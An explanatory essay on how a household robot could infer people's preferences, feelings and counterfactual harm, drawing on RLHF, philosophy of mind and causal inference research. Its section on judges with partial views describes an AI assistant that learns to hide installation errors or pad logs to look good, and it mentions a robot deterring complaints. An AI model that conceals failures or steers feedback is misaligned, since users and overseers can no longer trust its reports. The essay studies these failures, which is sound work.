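In the other version, the learner becomes Boltzmann-rational, and the observer can infer how much worse the other options are from how often the learner chooses them. Suppose the resident ends up choosing chamomile 70 per cent of the time, mint 20 per cent and black tea 10 per cent. If β is 1 and the rewards are set to add up to zero, chamomile is worth about 1.07, mint −0.19 and black tea −0.88. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such estimates converge on the true rewards if the learner's own estimates do. They leave open whether other measures of the observer's error also have good guarantees in this version.

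The observer has to know β. If β were 2, the same choices would fit rewards half as large, because behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward. So the robot can't tell from tea-drinking alone whether the resident cares a lot and chooses carelessly, or cares half as much and chooses carefully. This matters when the robot has to compare the resident's wishes with a guest's.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

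The robot could ask the resident to judge its work instead of watching how they live. Developers train many chatbots this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of results, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and the system learns to maximize that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if the judges don't see everything. Each judge uses what they can see to guess what happened, and prefers the result with the higher expected return under that guess, so the system learns to do what looks best to the judge.

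In their first example, an AI assistant installs a driver on a user's computer and can then try to install the CUDA software package. The judge sees only a log. Installing CUDA successfully is worth 11 in total, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and skipping CUDA is worth 1. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which is worth −5 if the user slightly minds the concealment. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a judge who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have skipped it or hidden a failure. The judge then values that log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

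| What the assistant does | True expected return | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Skips CUDA | 1 | −2 |

The assistant learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which means that the judge overestimates the policy's results by more than it overestimates the best policy's, and that the policy looks better than the best policy. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant once the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

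Suspicion can cause the opposite failure. In the second example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and tries to add a package called NumPy. By default, the log shows only errors. A quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long and annoying log 4, a failure −1 and not trying 0. The installation again works half the time, but the judge now thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that an empty log means success, so they value an empty log at 0.5.

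| What the assistant does | True expected return | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 0.5 |

The assistant learns to prove that it did the job by producing the long log, which the user doesn't want. This is *overjustification*, in which the judge underestimates the results by less, but the results are worse. A household robot with a sceptical owner might similarly learn to wake the owner to show them the clean kitchen.

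Lang and colleagues assume that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of these two failures when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

An algorithm could correct for the judge's limited view if it had a model of what the judge believes on seeing each log. In four simulated tests, the usual method never found the best policy, and the corrected one found it three times, once by luck. The correction can't recover information that is missing from the judge's choices. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the choices reveal only an average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward function that greatly favours suppressing errors can therefore fit the judge's choices perfectly.

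### What the resident feels

Even if the robot were sure what the resident prefers, it might not know what they feel, or whether they feel anything. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes an everyday version of the doubt, in which we are sometimes wrong about what another person is feeling, from a radical version, in which everyone else might be an automaton that behaves like a person but feels nothing.

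Both versions arise because people usually know their own feelings directly and other people's only through what they say and do. A. J. Ayer thought this limit was unavoidable, because nobody could have been someone else, whereas someone might have been born early enough to see a past event. He wrote that telepathy is "no better than the telephone" in this respect, since even a telepath who came to share another person's pain would be having a pain of their own.

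The traditional answer is an argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill gave in the nineteenth century. I have a body, and when something injures it I feel pain and cry out. Other people have similar bodies and cry out in similar circumstances, so they probably feel pain too. The main objection is that this generalizes from one case. The website Philosophy Talk compares it to seeing a box of tissues on the front seat of one car and inferring that two hundred similar cars on the freeway each have one. Alec Hyslop replies that one case can be enough if it shows a causal link. If physical states of my body cause my pain, and like causes have like effects, then similar states in other bodies will cause pain too. This is a better argument than the one about tissues, because the way a car works doesn't cause tissues to be on its seat. But it helps the household robot very little, because the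 robot's body is nothing like the resident's and the robot may have no feelings of its own to reason from.

Many philosophers now prefer an inference to the best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons best explain what their instruments show, and on this view we should believe in other people's feelings because they best explain what people do. Robert Pargetter argued that alternative explanations, such as God controlling everyone else like puppets, are implausible. This argument doesn't need to start from anyone's own case, so a robot could use it. Its weakness is that behaviour may have a purely physical explanation. If nerves and muscles fully explain a groan, an observer who has never felt pain has no obvious reason to add pain to the explanation. Andrew Melnyk therefore argued that the inference needs help from what we know of our own minds, which brings back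 part of the argument from analogy.

Behaviourists avoid the inference because, as McGinn explains in *Our Knowledge of Other Minds*, they identify states of mind with behaviour or dispositions to behave. If being distressed just means being disposed to cry, complain and withdraw, the fourth commitment becomes a set of forecasts that the robot can test. But an actor can fake a groan, and a paralysed patient can be in pain without showing it. A behaviourist can add dispositions, such as what the actor would say after the play, but someone determined enough to hide a pain might not show it under any conditions. A robot built on this definition would count that person as comfortable.

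Ludwig Wittgenstein's followers looked for a middle position, in which behaviour is a criterion for pain. On this view, behaviour is part of what gives the word "pain" its meaning, but it is not the same thing as pain. Philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what this relation is.

### Lewis on other people's experience

According to C. I. Lewis, a claim about the world has to imply that certain experiences would follow certain actions. A person can test whether a doorknob is there by reaching out and feeling something hard. The robot can't settle whether the resident has a headache this way, because only the resident can feel the headache, whatever the robot does.

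In *Experience and Meaning*, Lewis (1934) approached the problem of other minds by examining the logical positivists of Vienna, who tried to build all knowledge out of each person's own experience. He agreed that knowledge always belongs to someone, and that each of us knows other people's reports only as behaviour we perceive and interpret. But he argued that if a claim could mean only what its speaker can verify in their own experience at that moment, nobody could meaningfully talk about other minds, the past, the future or the wall behind them. Lewis considered this consequence absurd and therefore rejected that limit on meaning.

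He therefore distinguished two senses of "verifiable". In the first, a claim is verifiable if we could recognize the experiences that would confirm it if they occurred. In the second, we must also have a way to get from our present situation to those experiences. Only the first is necessary for meaning. His example was the far side of the Moon, which nobody had seen in 1934, although people could say what they would find if they flew there. He wrote that it doesn't matter for the question of meaning "whether such verifying experience is mine or is yours or is nobody's".

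By this standard, "the resident has a headache" is meaningful to anyone who knows what a headache is like, and it means more than "the resident will hold their head and ask for an aspirin." Lewis needed a result like this because his account of how to weigh actions that affect several people counts all their experiences.

It is harder to see how anyone could know that the claim is true. Lewis thought that knowledge, unlike meaning, requires some assurance of truth, and that we can lose this assurance when something prevents us from verifying a claim. He suggested judging an imagined test by how closely it resembles tests we can carry out. Flying around the Moon resembles walking around a house, but having another person's headache doesn't resemble anything we can do, for the reason Ayer gave. The distinction between the two senses therefore answers the objection that talk of other people's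 feelings is meaningless, but it doesn't explain how we know about those feelings. It may not even make the claim meaningful to the household robot. If the robot has never felt anything, it has no experience by which it could recognize a headache, however well it predicts the resident's use of the word.

### Asking the resident

The obvious solution is for the robot to ask the resident, who can say that the noise feels like a dull ache behind the eyes, that it was worse on Tuesday, and that they would still prefer a clean floor. The robot could hardly have learned this by watching. Some philosophers hold that testimony is a basic source of knowledge about other minds, meaning that it doesn't have to rest on another source.

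But a robot that relies on reports has to assume something about how those reports relate to feelings. Suppose it thinks the resident has a 50% chance of being distressed, and the resident says, "I'm fine."

| Chance of saying "I'm fine" | If distressed | If not distressed | Chance of distress after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frank resident | 10% | 95% | about 10% |
| A polite resident | 80% | 95% | about 46% |

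If the resident is the polite kind, the robot has learned almost nothing. To find out which kind of resident it has, it needs other evidence of when the resident is distressed.

The robot can get some of this evidence by comparing several signs. Suppose it records each evening whether the resident says they are upset, whether their heart is racing and whether they go to bed early. If an underlying state affects all three signs, and they are otherwise independent, the robot can divide the evenings into two kinds and estimate how often each sign appears in each kind, without anyone telling it which evenings were bad. But the figures fit equally well if the labels are swapped and the resident says "I'm upset" mostly on good evenings. This is the reversed pair again, because speech is behaviour, and a resident who always acts against their own wishes would also misreport them.

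The robot can work out which of the two kinds of evening to label "upset" if it assumes that people say they are upset more often when they are upset than when they aren't. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, but the robot can't get it from its recordings. The recordings also can't show that the two kinds of evening feel different to the resident, since an automaton could produce the same words and the same pulse. The robot's makers have to build in the belief that the resident has feelings, which people also assume about each other.

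Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They therefore reject simply using a person's own assessment of how rational they are. The robot could ask the same thing in different ways and on different days. Answers that stay the same are better evidence than a single answer, though a resident can be consistently wrong about what they will enjoy.

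The robot may also influence the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. A robot that became less responsive or slowed down after every complaint would soon receive fewer of them. Its forecast of complaints would be accurate, even though the resident might be more distressed than before. The makers could check for this by having a friend ask the resident about the robot while the robot is out of the house.

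## What would have happened otherwise

The household robot's fifth commitment is to leave nobody worse off than if it had not acted. Suppose the resident has a cold, the robot serves them a hot lemon drink at bedtime, and they feel worse in the morning. The robot can learn how the resident usually feels after the drink by serving it on some nights and not on others. It can then forecast the effect of serving the drink every night without ever doing so. But the commitment also covers this particular night. The cold might have got worse anyway, and the robot can't observe how the resident would have felt without the drink.

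### Seeing, doing and imagining

Computer scientists who study causation divide questions into three levels, which they call Pearl's causal hierarchy after Judea Pearl. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the levels with questions like these:

- *Observation*, or seeing: what does a sensor reading reveal about the state of the world?
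- *Intervention*, or doing: will my vehicle avoid an accident if I brake hard?
- *Counterfactual*, or imagining: was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?

Answers at one level don't settle the questions at the next. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. Suppose A works on the youngest 40 per cent of patients and B on the youngest 20 per cent.

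| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among the patients who now get it | 0% | 25% |
| Recovery if every patient got it | 40% | 20% |

In the clinic's records, patients given B do better than those given A, but only because the physicians give A to patients whom neither treatment can help. A randomized experiment would show that A is better.

The third level concerns individual patients. Take someone who got B and did not recover. Would A have worked? The example has an answer because it is a *structural causal model*. As Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, explain, such a model has a function for each observable variable, which calculates its value from its direct causes and an unobserved factor, together with a probability distribution for the unobserved factors. Once these factors are fixed, nothing is left to chance. In the clinic, the unobserved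 factor is age, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Use what happened to narrow down the unobserved factor. The patient got B, so they are not in the oldest fifth. They did not recover, so they are not in the youngest fifth either.
2. Replace the actual treatment with the alternative, A.
3. Recalculate the outcome. A works on the youngest 40 per cent, who make up a third of the remaining age range, so the probability that A would have worked is one in three.

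### Two treatments with the same survival rate

A household robot or a doctor rarely has such a complete model. Richens and colleagues use two imaginary treatments to show what is missing without one. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive.

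In their model, each patient has or lacks three traits: being able to survive the disease untreated (half of patients), being resistant to treatment 1 (40 per cent) and being allergic to treatment 2 (20 per cent). The traits are independent of each other, which gives these results for every 100 patients:

| Outcome | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
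| Lives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

### What the survival rates leave open

The last row of the table doesn't follow from the survival rates. Patients harmed by treatment 2 must be among the 20 in 100 who die when treated, so there can be at most 20 of them. There may be none, because all 20 might be among the 50 who would have died anyway. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the general limits. If s₁ is the survival rate with treatment and s₀ the rate without it, then

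max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ probability of harm ≤ min(1 − s₁, s₀)

For both treatments, the limits are 0 and 20 per cent. The 10 per cent figure for treatment 2 comes from assuming that the allergy is equally common among patients who would and wouldn't survive the disease. If only patients who would have died were allergic, the treatment would harm nobody, and if only patients who would have survived were allergic, it would harm 20 in 100. A trial with a million patients would measure the survival rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. Post-mortems wouldn't settle how many patients the treatment harms either, because they could show that a patient died of an allergic reaction but not that the patient would have survived the disease.

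A test that identified the patients who can survive untreated would determine how many patients the treatment harms. Everyone in that group lives without treatment and 80 per cent live with treatment 2, so the treatment harms exactly 20 per cent of the group, or 10 per cent of all patients. Dawid and Senn show that the upper and lower limits for a group are equal only when the outcome of at least one option is certain, which they call "a most unusual state of affairs".

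Near certainty is much more common, and it supports many everyday judgments. Suppose the robot bumps a table and a cup falls off and breaks. If a bump like that breaks a cup half the time, and an unbumped cup survives the evening 99.9 per cent of the time, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of at least 99.8 per cent that this cup would have survived without the bump. The robot can therefore be confident that it broke the cup, but not that its lemon drink made the cold worse.

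### Harm as a shortfall from a default

Many philosophers define harm by a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. On this account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn the account into a formula, which compares the actual outcome with the outcome of some default action, such as giving no treatment:

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)]

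The average is over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The maximum excludes cases where the person would have done worse under the default, and those cases count as benefit instead. If living has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1.

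In both cases, benefit minus harm equals the increase in the survival rate from treatment, which is 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any utility function. Although benefit and harm each depend on counterfactuals, their difference doesn't, so an agent that gives them equal weight can decide using survival rates alone. Counterfactuals affect the decision only if the agent gives harm extra weight. With an extra weight of 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

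The result also depends on the default. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition that considers everything else the agent could have done. If harm simply meant doing worse than under the best available option, the two treatments would be equally harmful, because 20 in 100 patients die on each and 16 of those 20 would have lived on the other. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo. This describes practice well, but no trial could show that a placebo is the right comparison. The robot's makers face the same choice, since "if it had not acted" could mean that the robot stood still all evening or that the resident never bought a robot and hired a cleaner.

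### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

An objective that avoids counterfactuals by scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1 can still favour harmful actions. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the average of a score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, as most objectives in machine learning are. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Richens and colleagues prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes come about after which the objective can favour a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change.

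In the example of the two treatments, the agent chooses treatment 1 when it has the designer's extra penalty. Now suppose the biology were different, so that treatment 1 is the one that kills people who would have lived and treatment 2 only ever helps, but all the survival rates stay the same. The agent would see the same data, so it would still choose treatment 1.

The theorem requires a default action and at least two others. The user must also care about outcomes, in the sense that the best result of any of these actions is better than the worst result of any other. The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It shows that a damaging change exists, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

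Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that penalizes harm by their formula never favours a strictly harmful action in any environment. But the agent must calculate the harm from a correct causal model of that environment. In the example, the change left every survival rate unchanged, so an agent with the old model would have no reason to update it and would keep choosing treatment 1. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to want a causal model, but doesn't show that an agent could learn one from outcomes.

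Another example shows how such a model helps an agent that has one. Alice has $80 in an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade. With a small penalty, the assistant changes the size of the investment, and with a large one, it cancels the investment. Either way, it treats losses that the market would have caused anyway as a reason to interfere. An assistant that penalizes harm enough makes the trade, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off.

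Richens and colleagues also apply the formula to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and average improvement by only 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that whatever is random about a patient's response would have been the same at another dose. Average results at each dose don't test that assumption.

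### Counterfactuals that experiments can settle

Some counterfactual probabilities follow from experiments. Dawid and Senn discuss an example by Scott Mueller and Pearl in which 49 per cent of men in a trial recover with a treatment and 21 per cent recover without it. Outside the trial, men choose whether to take the treatment, and 70 per cent do. The recovery rate there is 70 per cent both for those who take it and for those who don't.

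Thirty per cent of men decline the treatment, and 70 per cent of those men recover, which is 21 per cent of all men. The trial shows that only 21 per cent of all men would recover untreated, so the men who choose the treatment would never recover without it. The same calculation shows that the men who decline it would never recover with it. In this example, the treatment helps 49 per cent of men and harms 21 per cent.

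Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, call a counterfactual testable if its probability follows from the results of physical experiments. This calculation works whenever there are only two actions, whatever the causes of the choice. For other questions, they give a procedure that starts from a graph of what causes what. It copies the graph for each imagined situation, keeps the unobserved factors the same in every copy, and merges the variables that must be equal. It then either expresses the counterfactual in terms of experiments or reports failure. If it fails, there are two causal models that predict the same results for every possible experiment but give the counterfactual different probabilities, so no agent could tell by experiment which model is right. For example, the procedure fails for the probability that a patient would live with a treatment and die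 without it. Shpitser and Pearl point out that extra assumptions can make this probability testable, such as the assumption that the treatment never hurts anyone.

Even the successful calculation depends on the men in the trial resembling the men outside it, and Dawid and Senn think such a resemblance is highly implausible in practice. They describe an arthritis trial called TARGET, in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, but outcomes for patients who took lumiracoxib differed between the two parts of the trial.

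### Interrupting an intended action

An agent can avoid combining data from two groups by recording what it is about to do and then sometimes doing something else. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) illustrates this with a driver, Doc, and Rob, a computer in the steering wheel. Rob detects which way Doc wants to turn and sometimes turns the car the other way. Over many drives, Rob can learn how turning left works out when Doc wanted to turn right. This works only if Rob detects Doc's choice accurately and the road conditions stay the same until the car turns. The paper leaves open whether the method extends to a series of actions.

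The household robot could do this by itself. Suppose a neural network decides whether to serve the lemon drink, using cues from the camera that nobody has listed. Each evening the robot records the decision, then tosses a coin to determine whether to follow it. On evenings when the network decided to serve the drink, the resident feels better the next morning 60 per cent of the time with the drink and 80 per cent without it. The robot has learned that its own inclination to serve the drink is a reason not to. (Perhaps the network responds to coughing, and lemon irritates a sore throat.)

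In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which counterfactual quantities an agent can physically sample. They assume that each patient, evening or other unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. Giving the same patient the drug and later a placebo doesn't avoid this limit, because the patient may have changed in the meantime, for example by developing a tolerance. Under this assumption, an agent with full experimental control can sample a combination of results if and only if no variable has to respond to two different conditions in the same unit.

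The robot's experiment passes this test because the network decides once and the resident wakes up once. Now suppose the robot served the drink, the resident felt no better, and the robot asks how they would have felt without it. To sample the answer, the robot would have to observe the same morning both with and without the drink. Its data still limit the answer. On evenings when the network decided to serve the drink, the resident fails to improve 40 per cent of the time with it and improves 80 per cent of the time without it. So on between 20 and 40 per cent of such evenings, the resident would fail to improve with the drink but would improve without it. Given that the resident felt no better with the drink, the probability that they would have improved without it is therefore between 50 and 100 per cent.

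Some combinations that sound impossible can be tested by experiment. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that screens applicants with one model for admission and another for scholarships. The college wants to know how an applicant would do with the admissions model as a member of one race and with the scholarship model as a member of another. It can send the same CV to both models at once under different names. In 1,000 simulations, nearly half of the systems trained with ordinary experimental measures of fairness were still unfair by more than 5 percentage points on this counterfactual measure. Systems trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always passed.

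Recording intentions can also improve an agent's decisions. In another simulated example, a person tries to limit their time on a social media platform that exploits their habits. Each evening they choose between a desktop and a phone. The table shows how often they stay within their limit.

| How the person chooses | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Follows their inclination | 65% |
| Ignores it and picks the device that is best on average | 70% |
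| Notes their inclination, then picks the device that works best given it | 75% |
| Also logs in on a random device to see which adverts appear, then picks | 80% |

By 2026, researchers were building such choices into general methods. Bareinboim and colleagues examine agents that take their own intended actions into account, including the trade-off between following the best policy and preserving the agent's autonomy. Park and Lee restrict their agent to the counterfactual actions its equipment allows, because a counterfactual can be defined precisely in mathematics even if no experiment can produce it.

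The rule that each mechanism runs only once applies to residents, but often not to software. The household robot's makers could reset the robot to its state last night and run it again. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes an agent that picks up a red reward after the gate on the right opens. To find out what it would have done if the left gate had opened, an engineer with access to the internals of the agent and its environment can reset the episode, open the left gate instead and watch what the agent does. Without that access, the answer depends on prior knowledge of how similar agents behave.

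### Narrowing the bounds

Some experiments can narrow the range of a counterfactual probability even when none can determine it exactly. In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) calculate in advance how much each experiment is guaranteed to help. In their example, records of who took a treatment and who recovered put the probability that a person would recover if treated but not otherwise between 0 and 0.6. An experiment that measures recovery either with or without the treatment guarantees a range no wider than 0.5. Doing both experiments guarantees a range no wider than 0.4. The actual results may narrow it further.

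The problem gets worse over a series of decisions. If each of ten steps would have gone well with a probability between 0.9 and 1, the probability that all ten would have gone well could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives exact formulas for the range at each step. In one small example, an agent has moved from state 0 to state 1, and the question is where it would have gone if it had started in state 1 instead.

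| Basis for the answer | Chance of reaching state 0 | Chance of reaching state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast, ignoring what happened | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All causal models that fit the probabilities | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| One commonly assumed model, the Gumbel-max model | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| All models that also satisfy two extra assumptions | 0.4 | 0.6 |

One of the extra assumptions, *monotonicity*, is that an outcome that occurred doesn't become less likely in the imagined case, and an outcome that was possible but didn't occur doesn't become more likely. The other, *stability*, is that the outcome would have been different only if the imagined action favours the new outcome over the actual one more than the real action did. Both sound reasonable, and without them the formulas often give an uninformative range from 0 to 1.

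But the stability assumption would give a questionable answer about treatment 2. Death is more likely without treatment, so the assumption implies that nobody who died on treatment 2 would have lived without it, and that the treatment therefore harmed no one. In Richens and colleagues' model, the survival rates are the same, but the treatment harms 10 patients in 100. The survival data fit both answers, so the choice between them depends on what one believes about the allergy.

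*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, an October 2026 paper by the same researchers, adds the uncertainty that comes from limited data. They look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough expected result in every model that fits the data. For example, a different dose on one day might seem enough to have saved a patient with sepsis, but that conclusion might hold only if the estimated probabilities are exactly right.

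Physical knowledge can also supply the missing structure. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) concludes that data on what happened can identify the effects of actions under suitable assumptions, but that working out what would have happened in a particular case requires something more, such as a known simulator or the laws of motion. A robot that slid a cup 2 centimetres further than it predicted might assume it would have made the same error with a gentler push. According to the paper, this kind of assumption can fail when objects come into contact.

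### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that nobody should base decisions on counterfactuals. He and Stephen Senn call the counterfactual approach to choosing treatments "dangerously misguided", mainly because it can lead to more deaths. In the trial, the treatment helps 49 per cent of the men and harms 21 per cent. A doctor who gave harm three times the weight of benefit would compare 49 with 63 (three times 21) and withhold the treatment. Only 21 per cent of the men would then recover, when 49 per cent could have.

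In general, choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate, given everything the doctor knows about the patient, produces at least as many recoveries as any other rule that uses the same information. A rule that gives extra weight to harm therefore produces the same number of recoveries or fewer. The doctor could do better by asking each man whether he wants the treatment and following his answer, which would raise the recovery rate to 70 per cent. Dawid and Senn agree that this is useful, but note that it requires only the recovery rates among men who want the treatment and men who don't.

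They also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. In their view, "This patient would have lived untreated" makes sense only if the present state of the world and the laws of physics fully determine the future. Even then, the patient's survival might depend on events after the treatment decision. The claim has less support than the claim that a photon still exists after it has passed out of reach, because well-tested laws imply that the photon exists, while trials and laws of medicine usually imply only how many untreated patients live.

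Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, raise a concern about public policy without taking either side. If patients' utilities depend on counterfactuals, patients almost never find out how well they did by their own standard, and nobody can compare two policies by direct observation. An official who imposes such a standard makes everyone live by a belief that nobody can check. The official also needs a rule for choosing when the data give only a range. One rule minimizes the largest possible loss compared with the best choice, another maximizes the worst result, and a third assigns probabilities within the range. These rules can lead to different choices however much data the official collects.

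### Harm, blame and regret

Dawid and Senn show that their rule maximizes recoveries. Defenders of counterfactuals can accept all the arithmetic and still dispute whether an agent should maximize recoveries. Suppose a new version of treatment 2 causes an allergic reaction in only 15 per cent of patients. Its survival rate is then 85 per cent and, in Richens and colleagues' model, it kills 7.5 per cent of patients who would have lived. An agent that gives harm an extra weight of 1 scores it at 0.775 and still prefers treatment 1, which scores 0.8. In every 100 patients, 5 more die as a result, but treatment 1 itself kills nobody. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would find it appalling. Experiments can establish the 5 additional deaths, but not the 7.5 that the agent avoided causing, and neither number determines how much worse it is to kill a patient than to fail to save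 one.

The original treatments both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so preferring the less harmful one causes no extra deaths. Dawid and Senn's ethical argument doesn't apply there, though their doubts about whether anyone could know which treatment is less harmful still apply.

Blame is harder to explain without counterfactuals, because it concerns a single case that is already over. If a patient dies after treatment, the family wants to know whether the treatment caused the death, and the average recovery rate doesn't answer that. Courts in the United States ask whether the patient would have avoided the outcome "but for" the doctor's actions. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this language may be less counterfactual than it sounds. If liability requires certainty, a doctor is liable only when patients like this one were certain to live without the treatment and certain to die with it,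 and trials can in principle establish both. Their argument relies on that strict standard of proof, but people outside court also blame others when things would very likely have gone better, as with the broken cup, where experiments leave almost no room for doubt.

The alternative must also have been open to the agent. In *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield point out that structural causal models allow any change to any variable, while real agents need permission, authority and the cooperation of others. A nurse may not be to blame for failing to give a drug that only a doctor could prescribe.

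"Regret" has two easily confused meanings. In learning theory, it is how much worse an agent does than the best policy would. An outsider who can run both policies many times can estimate this. In everyday use, regret can be about a single case. A doctor who regrets treating a particular patient is thinking about what would have happened to that patient without treatment, which no one can observe. The doctor's regret may still be reasonable if nearly all similar patients survive without treatment.

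The robot's makers could reword the fifth commitment so that the robot can test it. Sarvet and Stensrud define *interventionist harm* as choosing an action with a lower expected utility than the alternative, given the relevant facts the decision-maker knows. For the household robot, this would mean never serving the lemon drink in circumstances where people do worse with it on average. The robot can find those circumstances by sometimes not serving the drink. But the new wording permits a drink that relieves four guests and makes a fifth ill, if the robot can't tell beforehand which guest will become ill. The original wording forbids that, and the robot could follow it safely only by serving drinks it already knew could hurt nobody.
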